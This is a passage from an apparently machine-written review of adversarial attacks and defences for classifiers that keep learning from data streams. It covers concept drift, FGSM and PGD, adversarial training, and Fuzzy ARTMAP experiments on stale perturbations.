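# Adversarial robustness of models trained incrementally on data streams

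## Attacks, defences and drift when a model keeps learning

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has altered its inputs to make it fail. In the standard example, an attacker changes every pixel of an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier assigns the image to the wrong class. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, researchers had found such inputs for spam filters by 2004 and for neural networks by 2013.

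Most research on adversarial robustness deals with models that don't change after training. Developers train the model on a fixed dataset, going over the data many times, and then test it. But many models in service keep changing. A malware detector needs regular updates because malware changes, and every update slightly shifts the boundary between "malicious" and "harmless". In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness then depends on when an attack was computed and against which version of the model, as well as on how strong the attack is.

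### Streams and model states

A data stream is, loosely, training data that arrive over time. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, define it as a way of accessing data in which the learning algorithm gets one instance per time step, in order of arrival, and no one knows which instance will be the last. A sensor produces a stream naturally, and an archive too big for memory becomes one when a program reads it batch by batch.

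In this section, f_0 is the model before any update, f_t is the model after t updates, and f_T is the deployed model. Cairns and colleagues count one training example as one update, but the same notation applies in other work, where an update may be a month of new files or a whole set of new classes.

In single-pass learning, the model processes each example once and then discards it. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) lists the constraints that usually come with this: little computation per example, memory that grows more slowly than the stream, and a model ready to predict at any moment. Read and Žliobaitė object that none of these follows from the data being a stream, and that researchers often impose them without asking whether real systems face them. That seems right for many systems; an antivirus company, for example, can keep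 its samples. This matters for security because only a developer who kept the old examples can compute new attacks on them against the current model.

An update that improves the model on new data can also damage it on old data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A little algebra shows how. Let θ be the model's parameters and L_old its loss on earlier data, where the loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. An update moves θ to θ − ηg, where g is the gradient of the loss on the new data and η is a small step size. To first order,

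L_old(θ − ηg) ≈ L_old(θ) − η ⟨∇L_old(θ), g⟩

so the old loss goes up whenever the inner product of the two gradients is negative, that is, whenever old and new data pull the parameters in conflicting directions. The usual remedy is replay: keep a small buffer of past examples and mix some into each new batch. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) explains its effect in these terms. With replay, g becomes a blend of old and new gradients, and many steps that would have hurt the old data become harmless. In the experiments there, replay cut forgetting sharply on streams whose phases interfered with each other, and made little difference where the data changed only mildly.

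*MIST* (2026) notes that single-pass streams make forgetting worse than ordinary training does, because each example appears only once and the data may be changing. It also says that researchers widely regard class-incremental learning, in which each stage adds new classes to one classifier, as the hardest setting. At test time the classifier must choose among all the classes so far, without being told which stage an input belongs to.

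Forgetting isn't always a fault, though. Cossu and colleagues point out that when new data contradict old data, the model should drop the old rule. Whether a model should forget therefore depends on what kind of change has occurred in the stream.

### Concept drift

Suppose that at time t the world generates inputs X and labels y with joint probability P_t(X, y). Concept drift means that this distribution changes. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, split it into two factors,

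P_t(X, y) = P_t(X) · P_t(y | X)

and either factor can move, or both can. A change in P(X) alone is virtual drift: different inputs turn up, but a given input still means what it meant before. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of a weather model that learned from autumn data and now receives winter data. A change in P(y | X) is real drift. The same input now deserves a different label, as when a familiar set of symptoms starts to point to a different illness.

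Monitoring the inputs alone can reveal virtual drift, but detecting real drift typically requires labelled data (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*). Labels often arrive late, so real drift can degrade a model's predictions for a while before anyone notices. Drift also varies in pace. In abrupt drift the distribution switches at once, in gradual drift the old and new distributions coexist until the new one takes over, and in incremental drift a single distribution changes continuously. Old conditions can also return, so forgetting them hurts performance.

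The terms are less settled than this suggests. Lu and colleagues write that virtual drift doesn't affect the decision boundary. This is true of the ideal boundary, the one a perfect classifier would draw, but the boundary a model has learned may still need to change. Cossu and colleagues describe a "zoom-in" drift, in which the data become concentrated in a region where training examples used to be sparse and the model had only a rough approximation of the boundary. The model then needs an update even though no label has changed its meaning. Cossu and colleagues also count the arrival of new classes as virtual drift, provided that all earlier inputs keep their labels.

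Malware fits awkwardly into all of these categories because some of its drift is itself an attack. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) observes that malware writers change their code partly to add functions and partly to escape detection. The paper distinguishes three policies for the defender: never retrain, retrain on a fixed schedule, or retrain only when a detector signals drift. Under either kind of retraining, the attackers' behaviour helps determine what the next version of the model learns.

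### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training data

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters the inputs to a deployed model but not the model itself. In a poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with the training data. A backdoor attack involves both, because the adversary plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to a test input to trigger the error. Training and deployment are separate in time for a frozen model, but a model that keeps learning is still training while deployed, so an input it receives may later become a training example.

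Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers, and there are many grades in between. An attacker without white-box access can use a transfer attack, which means computing the adversarial example on a substitute model and using it on the real target. An old copy of the target is an obvious substitute. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2025) studies an attacker who computes a perturbation on f_t and uses it on a later state f_{t+k}. Such a perturbation is stale because the model has changed since it was computed.

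Real attackers often use simpler methods than gradient attacks. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing gradients. Research concentrates on gradient attacks because they come closer to the worst case, which a defence has to withstand.

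To state a worst case one needs a limit on the attacker. The usual one is an ℓ∞ budget ε, which lets the attacker change every coordinate of the input, but none by more than ε. Kim and Lee, for instance, allow 8/255 on small colour photographs, about 3% of a pixel's range. The simplest attack within such a budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

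x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign and moves every pixel the full distance ε in that direction. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, this changes the score by εmn, so a change that is invisible in any one pixel adds up over thousands of them. Goodfellow and colleagues used this attack with ε = 0.25 on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

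FGSM takes one step, and for a neural network the direction of the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

x^(k+1) = Π( x^k + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x^k, y)) )

Here Π projects the result back to within ε of the original input. Implementations for images also clip it to the valid pixel range, and usually start from a random point within ε of the input.

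Poorly chosen settings for PGD can make a weak model look robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune and combines two PGD variants with automatic step sizes and two attacks of other kinds. For all but two of more than 50 published classifiers, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported.

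Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate counts differently: of the inputs that the model got right before the attack, it is the share that the attack turns into errors. If inputs that were wrong from the start count as failures, then

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

The difference between robust accuracy and attack success rate matters for models that forget. A model with 90% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 45%. If an update lowers clean accuracy to 60% and the attack success rate to 25%, robust accuracy is still 45%, although the model is now less accurate on clean inputs and harder to attack. Kim and Lee use the attack success rate for this reason.

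### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is to train on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E{ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

where E is the average over inputs and labels. The inner maximisation is the attack: find the perturbation δ within the budget that does the most harm to this model on this input. The outer minimisation is the training: choose parameters for which even that harm is small. In practice a developer alternates between the two, running PGD on each batch and then updating the model on the results.

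Evidence that training on adversarial examples helps goes back to the FGSM work. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training a larger version of their network on such examples. When they attacked the larger network with examples computed on a network without this training, the error rate was 19.6%. A white-box attacker could have used those same examples, so the white-box error rate should have been at least as high, which suggests that one-step FGSM was missing better attacks. With PGD, white-box attacks do more damage than transfer attacks, as expected. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against transfer attacks. Testing with transfer attacks alone would therefore have made the network look much more robust.

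Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, because every batch needs its own attack, and it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat. It is harder still for a model that keeps learning, because the inner maximum depends on θ, so the worst perturbation for a given x may change when θ does. Goodfellow and colleagues dealt with this within a single training run by continually regenerating their examples against the current model. On a stream, the developer has to choose between online generation, which remakes the attacks against each new state of the model, and offline generation, which makes them once against a fixed reference model and reuses them. Offline generation takes less computation, but it depends on the old perturbations staying relevant.

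### Why a perturbation belongs to one model

A classifier with three input features is enough to show how they can stop being relevant. It computes the score w · x and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. When an input's true class is positive, the score is also the margin, the amount by which the model gets it right.

For a linear model, FGSM finds the most harmful perturbation within the budget. It moves each input feature by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

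Take old weights (3, 1, −1), and suppose an update turns them into (3, −1, 1). The dominant weight hasn't moved, and the two small ones have swapped signs. Let ε = 0.1. An attacker who holds the old model computes the perturbation (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1), which lowers the old model's margin by 0.5. On the new model its effect is

3 × (−0.1) + (−1) × (−0.1) + 1 × (+0.1) = −0.1

because two of the three changes now push the score the wrong way for the attacker. A fresh attack on the new model is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), and it lowers the new margin by the full 0.5. The input (0.1, 0.5, 0.5) has a margin of 0.3 under both sets of weights, so the scores are easy to compare:

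| Input | Score, old model | Score, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered: (0.1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attack computed on the old model: (0.0, 0.4, 0.6) | −0.2 (wrong) | 0.2 (right) |
| Attack computed on the new model: (0.0, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 (right) | −0.2 (wrong) |

The new model classifies the stale adversarial example correctly but misclassifies the fresh one. It is no more robust than before, because the sum of its absolute weights is still 5 and an attacker with the same budget can shift its score by just as much. A tester who reused the old perturbations would count every positive input with a margin between 0.1 and 0.5 as robust, even though a fresh attack makes the model misclassify all of them. This is why f_T should be tested with attacks computed on f_T, a rule central to the work of Cairns and colleagues. Training has the same problem. A developer who updates the new model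 on the stale example trains it on a point it already classifies correctly, while the point it misclassifies never enters the training data.

Stale attacks are not necessarily weak. In a linear model, a stale perturbation loses strength only through weights that change sign. If the update had turned (3, 1, −1) into (2, 2, −1), the old perturbation would have been exactly as harmful as a fresh one. If it had instead flipped the sign of only the large weight, the old perturbation would have raised the margin. In a deep network, the signs that matter are those of the gradient, which differ from input to input. No simple sum predicts how many of them an update will flip, so one has to measure the number.

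For any model that keeps learning, we need to know whether old attacks still work, whether old defences still work, and whether an attacker can influence the model through its updates. If perturbations computed on a saved copy of f_t also fool f_T, the attacker needs no access to the current model. A model that resisted attack at time t may have lost that resistance by time T, either because later updates overwrote it or because the attacks it trained on no longer resemble the ones it faces. Old attacks can also stop working without the model becoming any harder to attack, as in the table. Somebody who can place examples in the stream has some influence over f_T, and may not need to perturb a test input.

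## Fuzzy ARTMAP: a single-pass classifier trained on outdated attacks

Cairns and colleagues ran their streaming experiments on Fuzzy ARTMAP, a neural network that learns without gradients. Carpenter, Grossberg and colleagues introduced it in *Fuzzy ARTMAP* (1992) for learning from examples that arrive in any order. It stores examples, alone or in small groups, and gives a new input the label of the stored group that fits it best. It learns from each example once, without replay. Researchers can inspect what it has stored, which helps them work out why training on old attacks goes wrong.

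### How Fuzzy ARTMAP learns and predicts

An input x has d features between 0 and 1, which for an image are the brightnesses of its pixels. The network first appends the complement of every feature, a step called complement coding:

I(x) = [x; 1 − x]

The entries of I(x) always add up to d, so a bright image can't win a comparison just because its numbers are larger.

The network learns a list of categories. Each category has one class label and a weight vector w_j with 2d entries, which describe a box in the input space. The first half of w_j holds the lower corner of the box, and the second half holds one minus the upper corner. For each category the network computes a choice score T_j and a match score M_j:

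T_j = |I ∧ w_j| / (α + |w_j|)

M_j = |I ∧ w_j| / |I|

Here |v| is the sum of the entries of v, ∧ takes the smaller of the two entries at each position, and α is a small constant (0.001 in these experiments). The network picks the category with the highest choice score and checks whether its match score reaches a threshold ρ, called the vigilance. If it doesn't, the network tries the category with the next highest choice score. If no category passes, the network creates a new one with w = I.

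When a category does pass, it absorbs the example by what is called fast learning:

w_new = I ∧ w_old

This enlarges the box just enough to contain the new example.

In an example with two features and a vigilance of 0.9, the first input, (0.2, 0.3), has the code (0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7), which becomes the first category. The second input, (0.3, 0.4), has the same label and the code (0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6). The element-wise minimum of the two codes is (0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.6), which sums to 1.8, so the match is 1.8/2 = 0.9. The category absorbs the input, and its box now runs from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.4). For a third input, (0.5, 0.4), the match is only 0.8, so the network creates a second category.

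The network uses training labels through a rule called match tracking. If the winning category has the wrong label for a training example, the network raises the vigilance just enough to reject that category and resumes the search. The example then joins a category of the right class that fits it more closely, or starts a new one. At test time, the network outputs the winning category's label.

High vigilance keeps boxes small. The match equals 1 − S/d, where S is the sum of the box's side lengths after it has grown to include the input. At a vigilance of 0.9, the sides can therefore average at most a tenth of the pixel range. Cairns and colleagues use this setting for all their defences because it gave the best robustness. Few images are then close enough to share a box, so on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network ends up with about 56,000 categories for 60,000 training images.

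For a category that holds a single image z, the choice score is (d − ‖x − z‖₁)/(α + d), which is highest for the stored image with the smallest total pixel difference from x. At this vigilance, Fuzzy ARTMAP is therefore close to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, so older work on the robustness of nearest neighbours is relevant to the results below.

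### An attack for a winner-take-all classifier

Gradient attacks such as PGD need a loss that changes when the input changes slightly. Fuzzy ARTMAP outputs the label of one winning category. A small change in the input usually doesn't change the winner, so the gradient of the output is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to change the input.

The choice scores underneath do vary with the input. Cairns and colleagues built an attack called WB-Softmax on them. It turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax and adds up the probabilities of all the categories C_c that carry the label c:

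p_c = Σ_{j ∈ C_c} exp(T_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(T_k/τ)

The attack runs PGD on the loss −log p_y, where y is the true class. It uses the softmax only to compute this loss and leaves the classifier unchanged.

The temperature τ determines how closely this loss follows the real competition. If two categories have choice scores of 0.95 and 0.93, the leader gets 88% of the probability with τ = 0.01 but only 55% with τ = 0.1. In a network with thousands of categories, a high temperature lets many distant categories blur the gradient. On USPS, a smaller set of handwritten digits, the attack at a budget of 0.20 fooled the undefended network on 94% of inputs with τ = 0.01 but on only 54% with τ = 0.1. The number of PGD steps matters even more. In separate runs on USPS, the undefended network's accuracy, averaged over all budgets, was 72.0% under one-step FGSM and 18.6% under 20 steps of PGD.

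At the largest budget, 0.35, WB-Softmax fooled undefended networks on 89% to 100% of the inputs they had classified correctly. Perturbations computed on an ordinary convolutional network and transferred to Fuzzy ARTMAP succeeded much less often on three of the four datasets, with success rates of 18% on MNIST, 41% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 12% on EMNIST-Letters (handwritten letters). On USPS, their success rate was 97%.

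*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a similar, earlier attack that replaces a nearest-neighbour classifier with a softmax over its distances to the training points and follows the softmax's gradient. When every category holds one image, WB-Softmax has the same form but uses total pixel difference instead of squared distance.

In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) computed the exact smallest perturbation that fools a nearest-neighbour classifier by searching the regions around the training points. Across nine datasets, the older softmax attack needed perturbations 1.5 to 6 times as large. Cairns and colleagues carefully tuned the temperature and steps of WB-Softmax, so it may come closer to the optimum. The white-box accuracies below are still upper limits, because a better attack could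 lower them.

### Offline, online, selective and two-stage training

The training experiments vary two choices. One is when the developer computes the attacks. In the offline version, the network first learns all the clean images, the developer then computes one perturbation per image against this clean-trained network, f_ref, and the network trains on the results. In symbols, with A for the attack and U for the update,

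x_adv = A(f_ref, x, y), then f_t = U(f_{t−1}; x_adv, y)

The online version attacks the current network instead:

x_adv = A(f_{t−1}, x_t, y_t), then f_t = U(f_{t−1}; x_adv, y_t)

In online generation, the network learns the clean version of each image as it arrives, the developer attacks the updated network, and the network then learns the attacked version. Offline generation requires returning to images the network has already learned, so only online generation works on a strict stream, where each image is discarded after use.

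The other choice is which perturbations to learn from. Standard training updates the network on all of them, while selective training updates it only on those that cause an error (f(x_adv) ≠ y).

Cairns and colleagues also propose a two-stage schedule that uses online generation and selective updates in both stages. The first stage draws its attack budgets from 0.05 to 0.15, and the second from 0.15 to 0.35. This is meant to let the network adapt to moderate perturbations before it is trained on large ones, which could otherwise disturb its categories too early.

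They tested these variants on USPS (7,291 training images of 16 × 16 pixels), MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (60,000 each, 28 × 28) and EMNIST-Letters (124,800 images in 26 classes). For each variant, they trained networks with three random seeds, then attacked the final network with 20-step PGD at seven budgets from 0.05 to 0.35. Even the smallest budget exceeds the 8/255 common for colour photographs.

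Each test used 1,000 images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The resulting accuracy is therefore one minus the attack success rate. Clean accuracy lay between about 80% and 95%, and converting the figures to robust accuracy over all inputs doesn't change the main rankings. Averaged over the budgets (as an area under the curve), the white-box accuracies were:

| Training | USPS | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST-Letters |
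|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.7% | 61.5% | 24.4% | 37.1% |
| Offline, standard | 12.6% | 14.8% | 14.9% | 13.0% |
| Online, standard | 25.9% | 51.2% | 34.0% | 26.9% |
| Offline, selective | 25.4% | 53.6% | 35.1% | 27.2% |
| Online, selective | 24.7% | 53.0% | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| Two-stage | 28.2% | 64.5% | 41.3% | 39.8% |

### A defence that helps against one attack and hurts against another

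Standard offline training made the network easier to attack on every dataset, especially MNIST. On MNIST at a budget of 0.30, the undefended network classified 31.7% of the test images correctly, while the network with offline training classified none correctly.

A developer who tested only with transfer attacks could have concluded the opposite. Against perturbations from the convolutional network, offline training had the highest average accuracy of any variant on both USPS and Fashion-MNIST. It reached 63.8% on USPS, compared with 48.4% without a defence, and 82.1% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 79.8%. Offline training also ranked first on Fashion-MNIST against attacks from a second convolutional network, which was trained to have smoother gradients so that its attacks would transfer better.

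The reversal appears on only two of the four datasets, USPS and Fashion-MNIST, and on Fashion-MNIST the gain against transfer attacks is just 2.3 points. Most of the contrast comes from USPS, where transfer attacks were already strong against the undefended network. On MNIST and EMNIST-Letters, offline training lowered accuracy against transfer attacks too, by about 3 and 12 points. The undefended networks on those two datasets already scored above 92% against such attacks, so they had little room to improve.

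These transfer attacks were also computed on a different kind of network trained on the same data, rather than on an earlier state of Fuzzy ARTMAP. The experiment therefore tests whether a defence built from old attacks protects the final model, but it doesn't measure whether an attacker could still use the old attacks.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) did something similar without a stream. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, they deliberately trained image classifiers partly on perturbations computed against other, fixed networks. When a network trains only on one-step attacks against itself, it can learn to make its own gradient misleading, so that the attack becomes weak and the training looks successful. It cannot weaken attacks computed against a fixed outside network in this way. Compared with adversarial training on the network's own one-step attacks, the method lowered the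 highest error rate of one of their networks over a set of transfer attacks from 40.8% to 34.0%. However, the network's error rate under a one-step white-box attack rose from 26.6% to 30.0%, and iterative white-box attacks still defeated it.

So training on another model's perturbations can make a model resistant to transfer attacks without making it resistant to white-box attacks. In the work of Tramèr and colleagues, however, the trained network still did much better under the one-step white-box attack than the undefended network, which had an error rate of 69.6%. Fuzzy ARTMAP did worse than with no defence, and that needs a further explanation.

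### Is staleness the cause?

Cairns and colleagues attribute the collapse to stale perturbations, which were computed offline against the clean-trained network before adversarial training changed it. If they are right, the network learns patterns that many models share but gains no protection against an attack computed on its final state.

Stale attacks are only part of the problem. Regenerating them helps, since standard online training beats standard offline training on all four datasets, but Cairns and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't sufficient. Standard online training scores 51.2% on MNIST, about 10 points below no defence, and trails no defence by about the same margin on EMNIST-Letters.

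Online attacks also become outdated. A perturbation computed after the first hundred images targets the network as it was at that point, and the network trains on it only once. By the end of the stream, it may be as outdated as an offline perturbation, or more so, because offline perturbations target a network that has learned all the clean data. Online generation keeps each attack aligned with the network that is about to learn from it, but it can't keep the early attacks aligned with f_T.

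The results for the selective variants are even harder to explain with the simple account. With selective updating, offline and online training score within 1.4 points of each other on every dataset, and offline is slightly ahead each time. On MNIST, the filter alone raises the offline score from 14.8% to 53.6%. If old perturbations were bad training material, selective offline training should also have scored poorly.

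How strongly this result counts against staleness depends on which network the filter uses. The filter keeps a perturbation when f(x_adv) ≠ y, but the published pseudocode doesn't specify which network f is. If f is the current network, the filter removes every perturbation that has stopped working. Offline selective training then learns only from old attacks that still succeed, so its good score is what we would expect if staleness were the problem. If f is the fixed reference network, the filter removes only perturbations that never worked. Stale perturbations remain in the training data, and the good score is strong evidence against staleness. The current network is more likely, because the pseudocode uses the term "fixed clean-trained model" for generating the attacks but only f for the filter test. Running the experiment with each version of the filter would settle the question.

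The category counts suggest how a perturbation that no longer works could do harm. On MNIST, standard offline training ends with about 103,000 categories, about 47,000 more than clean training alone. The network had learned 60,000 perturbed images, so existing categories must have absorbed roughly a fifth of them. The same calculation gives about a fifth for EMNIST-Letters and for USPS, though the USPS counts are rounded and allow only a rough estimate. For standard online training, it gives a tenth or less on all three datasets.

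Absorption is most likely when the network already classifies the perturbed image correctly, because then the winning category has the right label, match tracking doesn't activate, and the category's box expands to include the image. A larger box is easier for an attacker to reach from another class, because there is less distance to cover in every pixel along which the box has grown. Learning from a perturbation that has stopped working may therefore be harmful as well as useless. Selective updating would prevent this by skipping the perturbed image. No run isolates the effect, but in a further experiment on USPS, described below, robustness also collapsed when categories absorbed more perturbed images.

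Online training mostly creates new categories, so stretched boxes can't explain why it does worse than no defence on two datasets. The older work on nearest neighbours suggests why adding categories can also hurt. If a line has a training point of class A at 0 and one of class B at 1, the boundary lies at 0.5, so an input at either point has to move by 0.5 to be misclassified. An attacker with a budget of 0.55 moves the A point to 0.55 and the B point to 0.45, and the developer adds both to the training set with their correct labels. The order is now A, B, A, B, with boundaries at 0.225, 0.5 and 0.775. The classifier gets both perturbed points right, but an input at 0 needs to move by only a little more than 0.225 to be misclassified.

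Yang and colleagues found this on real data. They attacked each training point once, added the results to the training set with correct labels, and measured how far an attacker then had to move an input. For the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, this distance shrank on eight of nine datasets, in the worst case to 61% of its original value. Their own method, adversarial pruning, increased it on all nine. Adversarial pruning deletes the fewest training points needed to leave points of different classes at least a set distance apart.

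They too computed their attacks on the classifier before it had learned from them, so their result doesn't rule out staleness either. It does show that a classifier that stores its training points can become less robust by storing adversarial ones, even when the data is fixed rather than streamed.

The use of outdated attacks plausibly explains part of the gap between standard offline and standard online training. It doesn't explain why adversarial training with fresh attacks can be worse than no adversarial training. The choice of training perturbations seems to matter at least as much as their age.

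The results for the two-stage schedule are consistent with this. It is the only variant that does better than no defence on all four datasets, by 16.9 points on Fashion-MNIST and by 2.7 to 6.5 points on the others. Cairns and colleagues attribute this to both the gradual rise in budgets and the selective filter. The range of budgets may matter more than their order, but no variant tests this by using the same mix of budgets in random order. The schedule is not better at every budget, since on USPS at 0.30 it keeps 5.4% accuracy while standard online training keeps 10.6%.

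The gains require more memory and time. The two-stage network for EMNIST-Letters has 228,000 categories, twice as many as the undefended one, and it compares the input with all of them for every prediction. On USPS, training with selective updates and 20-step attacks took 79 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for clean training.

### When old perturbations stay useful

Earlier research on ordinary adversarial training found that old perturbations can be worth keeping. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied networks trained for many epochs, or passes over a fixed dataset. They saved copies of a network from the three epochs before a given one, attacked each copy, and tried the perturbations on the later network. They measured transfer by the ratio of the two networks' error rates and the ratio of their losses, and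 both were above 0.93. The ratios were lower between networks trained in the same way from different random starts.

They used this to make training faster. The usual method starts each attack from the original image in every epoch, while theirs starts from the perturbation saved in the previous epoch and improves it with as little as one more gradient step on the current network. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a network trained their way with one attack step per epoch kept 51.0% accuracy under a 20-step attack after 134 minutes of training. The usual method, with ten attack steps per epoch, reached 47.1% after 2,027 minutes.

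This doesn't contradict the results for Fuzzy ARTMAP, because Zheng and colleagues correct each old perturbation against the current network before training on it. Their method therefore lies somewhere between offline and online generation. Each perturbation is also only one epoch old when they correct it, and the network has changed little in that time.

They also found limits to reuse. Parameters change drastically early in training, and perturbations from that period "tend to be useless for subsequent epochs", so on CIFAR-10 they discarded the accumulated perturbations every ten epochs and started again. Reuse also worked less well when the old perturbation no longer lined up with the image. Training pipelines usually shift and flip images at random, and when Zheng and colleagues carried perturbations over without undoing those changes, accuracy under attack dropped from 51.0% to 42.6%.

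The method needs every image again in every epoch, so it can't be used on a strict stream. With a replay buffer, a developer could store each perturbation next to its image and update it with a step or two against the current model whenever the image is replayed. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on how much the model changes between replays. For Fuzzy ARTMAP, one could measure the effect of these changes directly by counting how many of the offline perturbations still fool the network at various points during adversarial training. The count would also show how much of the damage could be due to outdated perturbations.

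### Crowded categories and a remedy that changed nothing

Fuzzy ARTMAP's categories can be inspected directly, so Cairns and colleagues could measure how adversarial training changed them. They tracked the overlap between categories of different classes and the minimum separation, defined as one minus the largest such overlap. On USPS, selective adversarial training raised the number of categories from 6,058 to 11,434 and reduced the minimum separation from 0.036 to 0.008. They call this reduction separation collapse and attribute poor robustness at large budgets to it.

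For two categories that hold one image each, the measure of separation reduces to the average difference per pixel between the images. By this measure, some loss of separation is unavoidable. The network treats an adversarial example as similar to the wrong class, so storing it under its true label puts a category of one class right beside categories of another. Cairns and colleagues attribute the collapse to existing categories expanding into each other, but new categories can also lower the minimum separation, even if no existing category expands.

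Their remedy is to check each expansion before a category absorbs an adversarial example. The network calculates how large the category's box would become and how much it would overlap with categories of other classes. If the overlap exceeds a threshold θ, the network creates a new category instead.

On USPS the rule had no useful setting. Every θ from 0.001 to 0.1 blocked all absorptions and gave identical results, with 26.2% average accuracy. Standard online training without the rule scored 25.9%, a difference within the variation between seeds. With θ = 0.5 the rule allowed about 23% of absorptions, and accuracy fell to 11.9%. With the check effectively switched off, about 83% of absorptions occurred and accuracy was 15.9%.

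The rule added nothing because standard online training already does what the rule requires. A successful attack makes a category of the wrong class win, match tracking raises the vigilance, and the network usually has to create a new category. On USPS, the network had about 6,000 categories after clean training and 13,000 after standard online training on 7,291 perturbed images, which is nearly one new category per image.

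The low thresholds were also unattainable. Under the published formula, the overlap between two single-image categories is one minus their average pixel difference, so an overlap below 0.1 would require images whose pixels differ on average by more than 90% of the brightness range. The formula does not easily explain how 23% of absorptions passed at 0.5, so the code may compute overlap somewhat differently. Cairns and colleagues suggest that a better rule might refuse only absorptions that increase the overlap between classes.

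An earlier poster on the same project, *Robustness of Fuzzy ARTMAP to Adversarial Attacks and Progressive Adversarial Training* (2026), still listed the rule as an improvement at large budgets. At a budget of 0.30 on USPS, the rule does better than the selective variants but worse than standard online training. The network keeps 9.7% accuracy with the rule, compared with 2.6% for online selective training, 5.4% for the two-stage schedule and 10.6% for standard online training.

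### A rejection score that reverses

The match score measures how well an input fits its assigned category, so an operator could also use it to refuse low-scoring inputs or pass them to a person. This works moderately well on the undefended USPS network, where clean images have an average match of 0.997 and adversarial ones 0.987. Cairns and colleagues report an AUC of 0.72 for this detector, which means a randomly chosen adversarial image has a 72% chance of scoring lower than a randomly chosen clean one, compared with 50% for random guessing.

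After selective adversarial training, the order reverses. Adversarial images now average 0.983 and clean ones 0.968, and the AUC drops to 0.38. An operator who kept the old rule would be more likely to reject a clean image than an adversarial one.

The learning rule is part of the reason. When a category absorbs an adversarial example with code I, its weights change from w to I ∧ w. The example's match to that category then depends on I ∧ (I ∧ w), which equals I ∧ w, so the match stays the same. Often the network instead creates a new category for the example, which raises the match to 1, the maximum. Later attacks that resemble the learned examples can then have high match values too.

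A high match doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. The category with the highest choice score wins, and it can belong to the wrong class even when its match is excellent. Cairns and colleagues prove that after selective training, a misclassified input can have a higher match than a correctly classified one.

An AUC of 0.38 still carries some signal, because rejecting inputs with high scores instead of low ones would give 0.62 on the same data. But an operator would need labelled attacks on the updated network to discover that the direction had changed, and it could change again. After an update, the operator therefore has to test the rejection rule on new attacks, as with the classifier, and reset the rule's threshold.

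## Do old attacks still work after a classifier learns new classes?

The Fuzzy ARTMAP experiments did not show whether old attacks can still fool the finished model. Studies of image classifiers that learn new classes in stages seem to conflict on this question. Kim and Lee found that perturbations computed on the first version of a model often fool the last one. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that existing attacks often stop working after a few updates. Much of the conflict comes from the groups' different definitions of a successful attack.

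### Attacks computed on an earlier stage

Kim and Lee's attacker has a saved copy, f_a, of the model from stage a and wants to fool the final model, f_T. They divided MNIST into five stages of two digits each, and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten stages of ten classes each. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and a residual network, a common design for image classifiers, on CIFAR-100.

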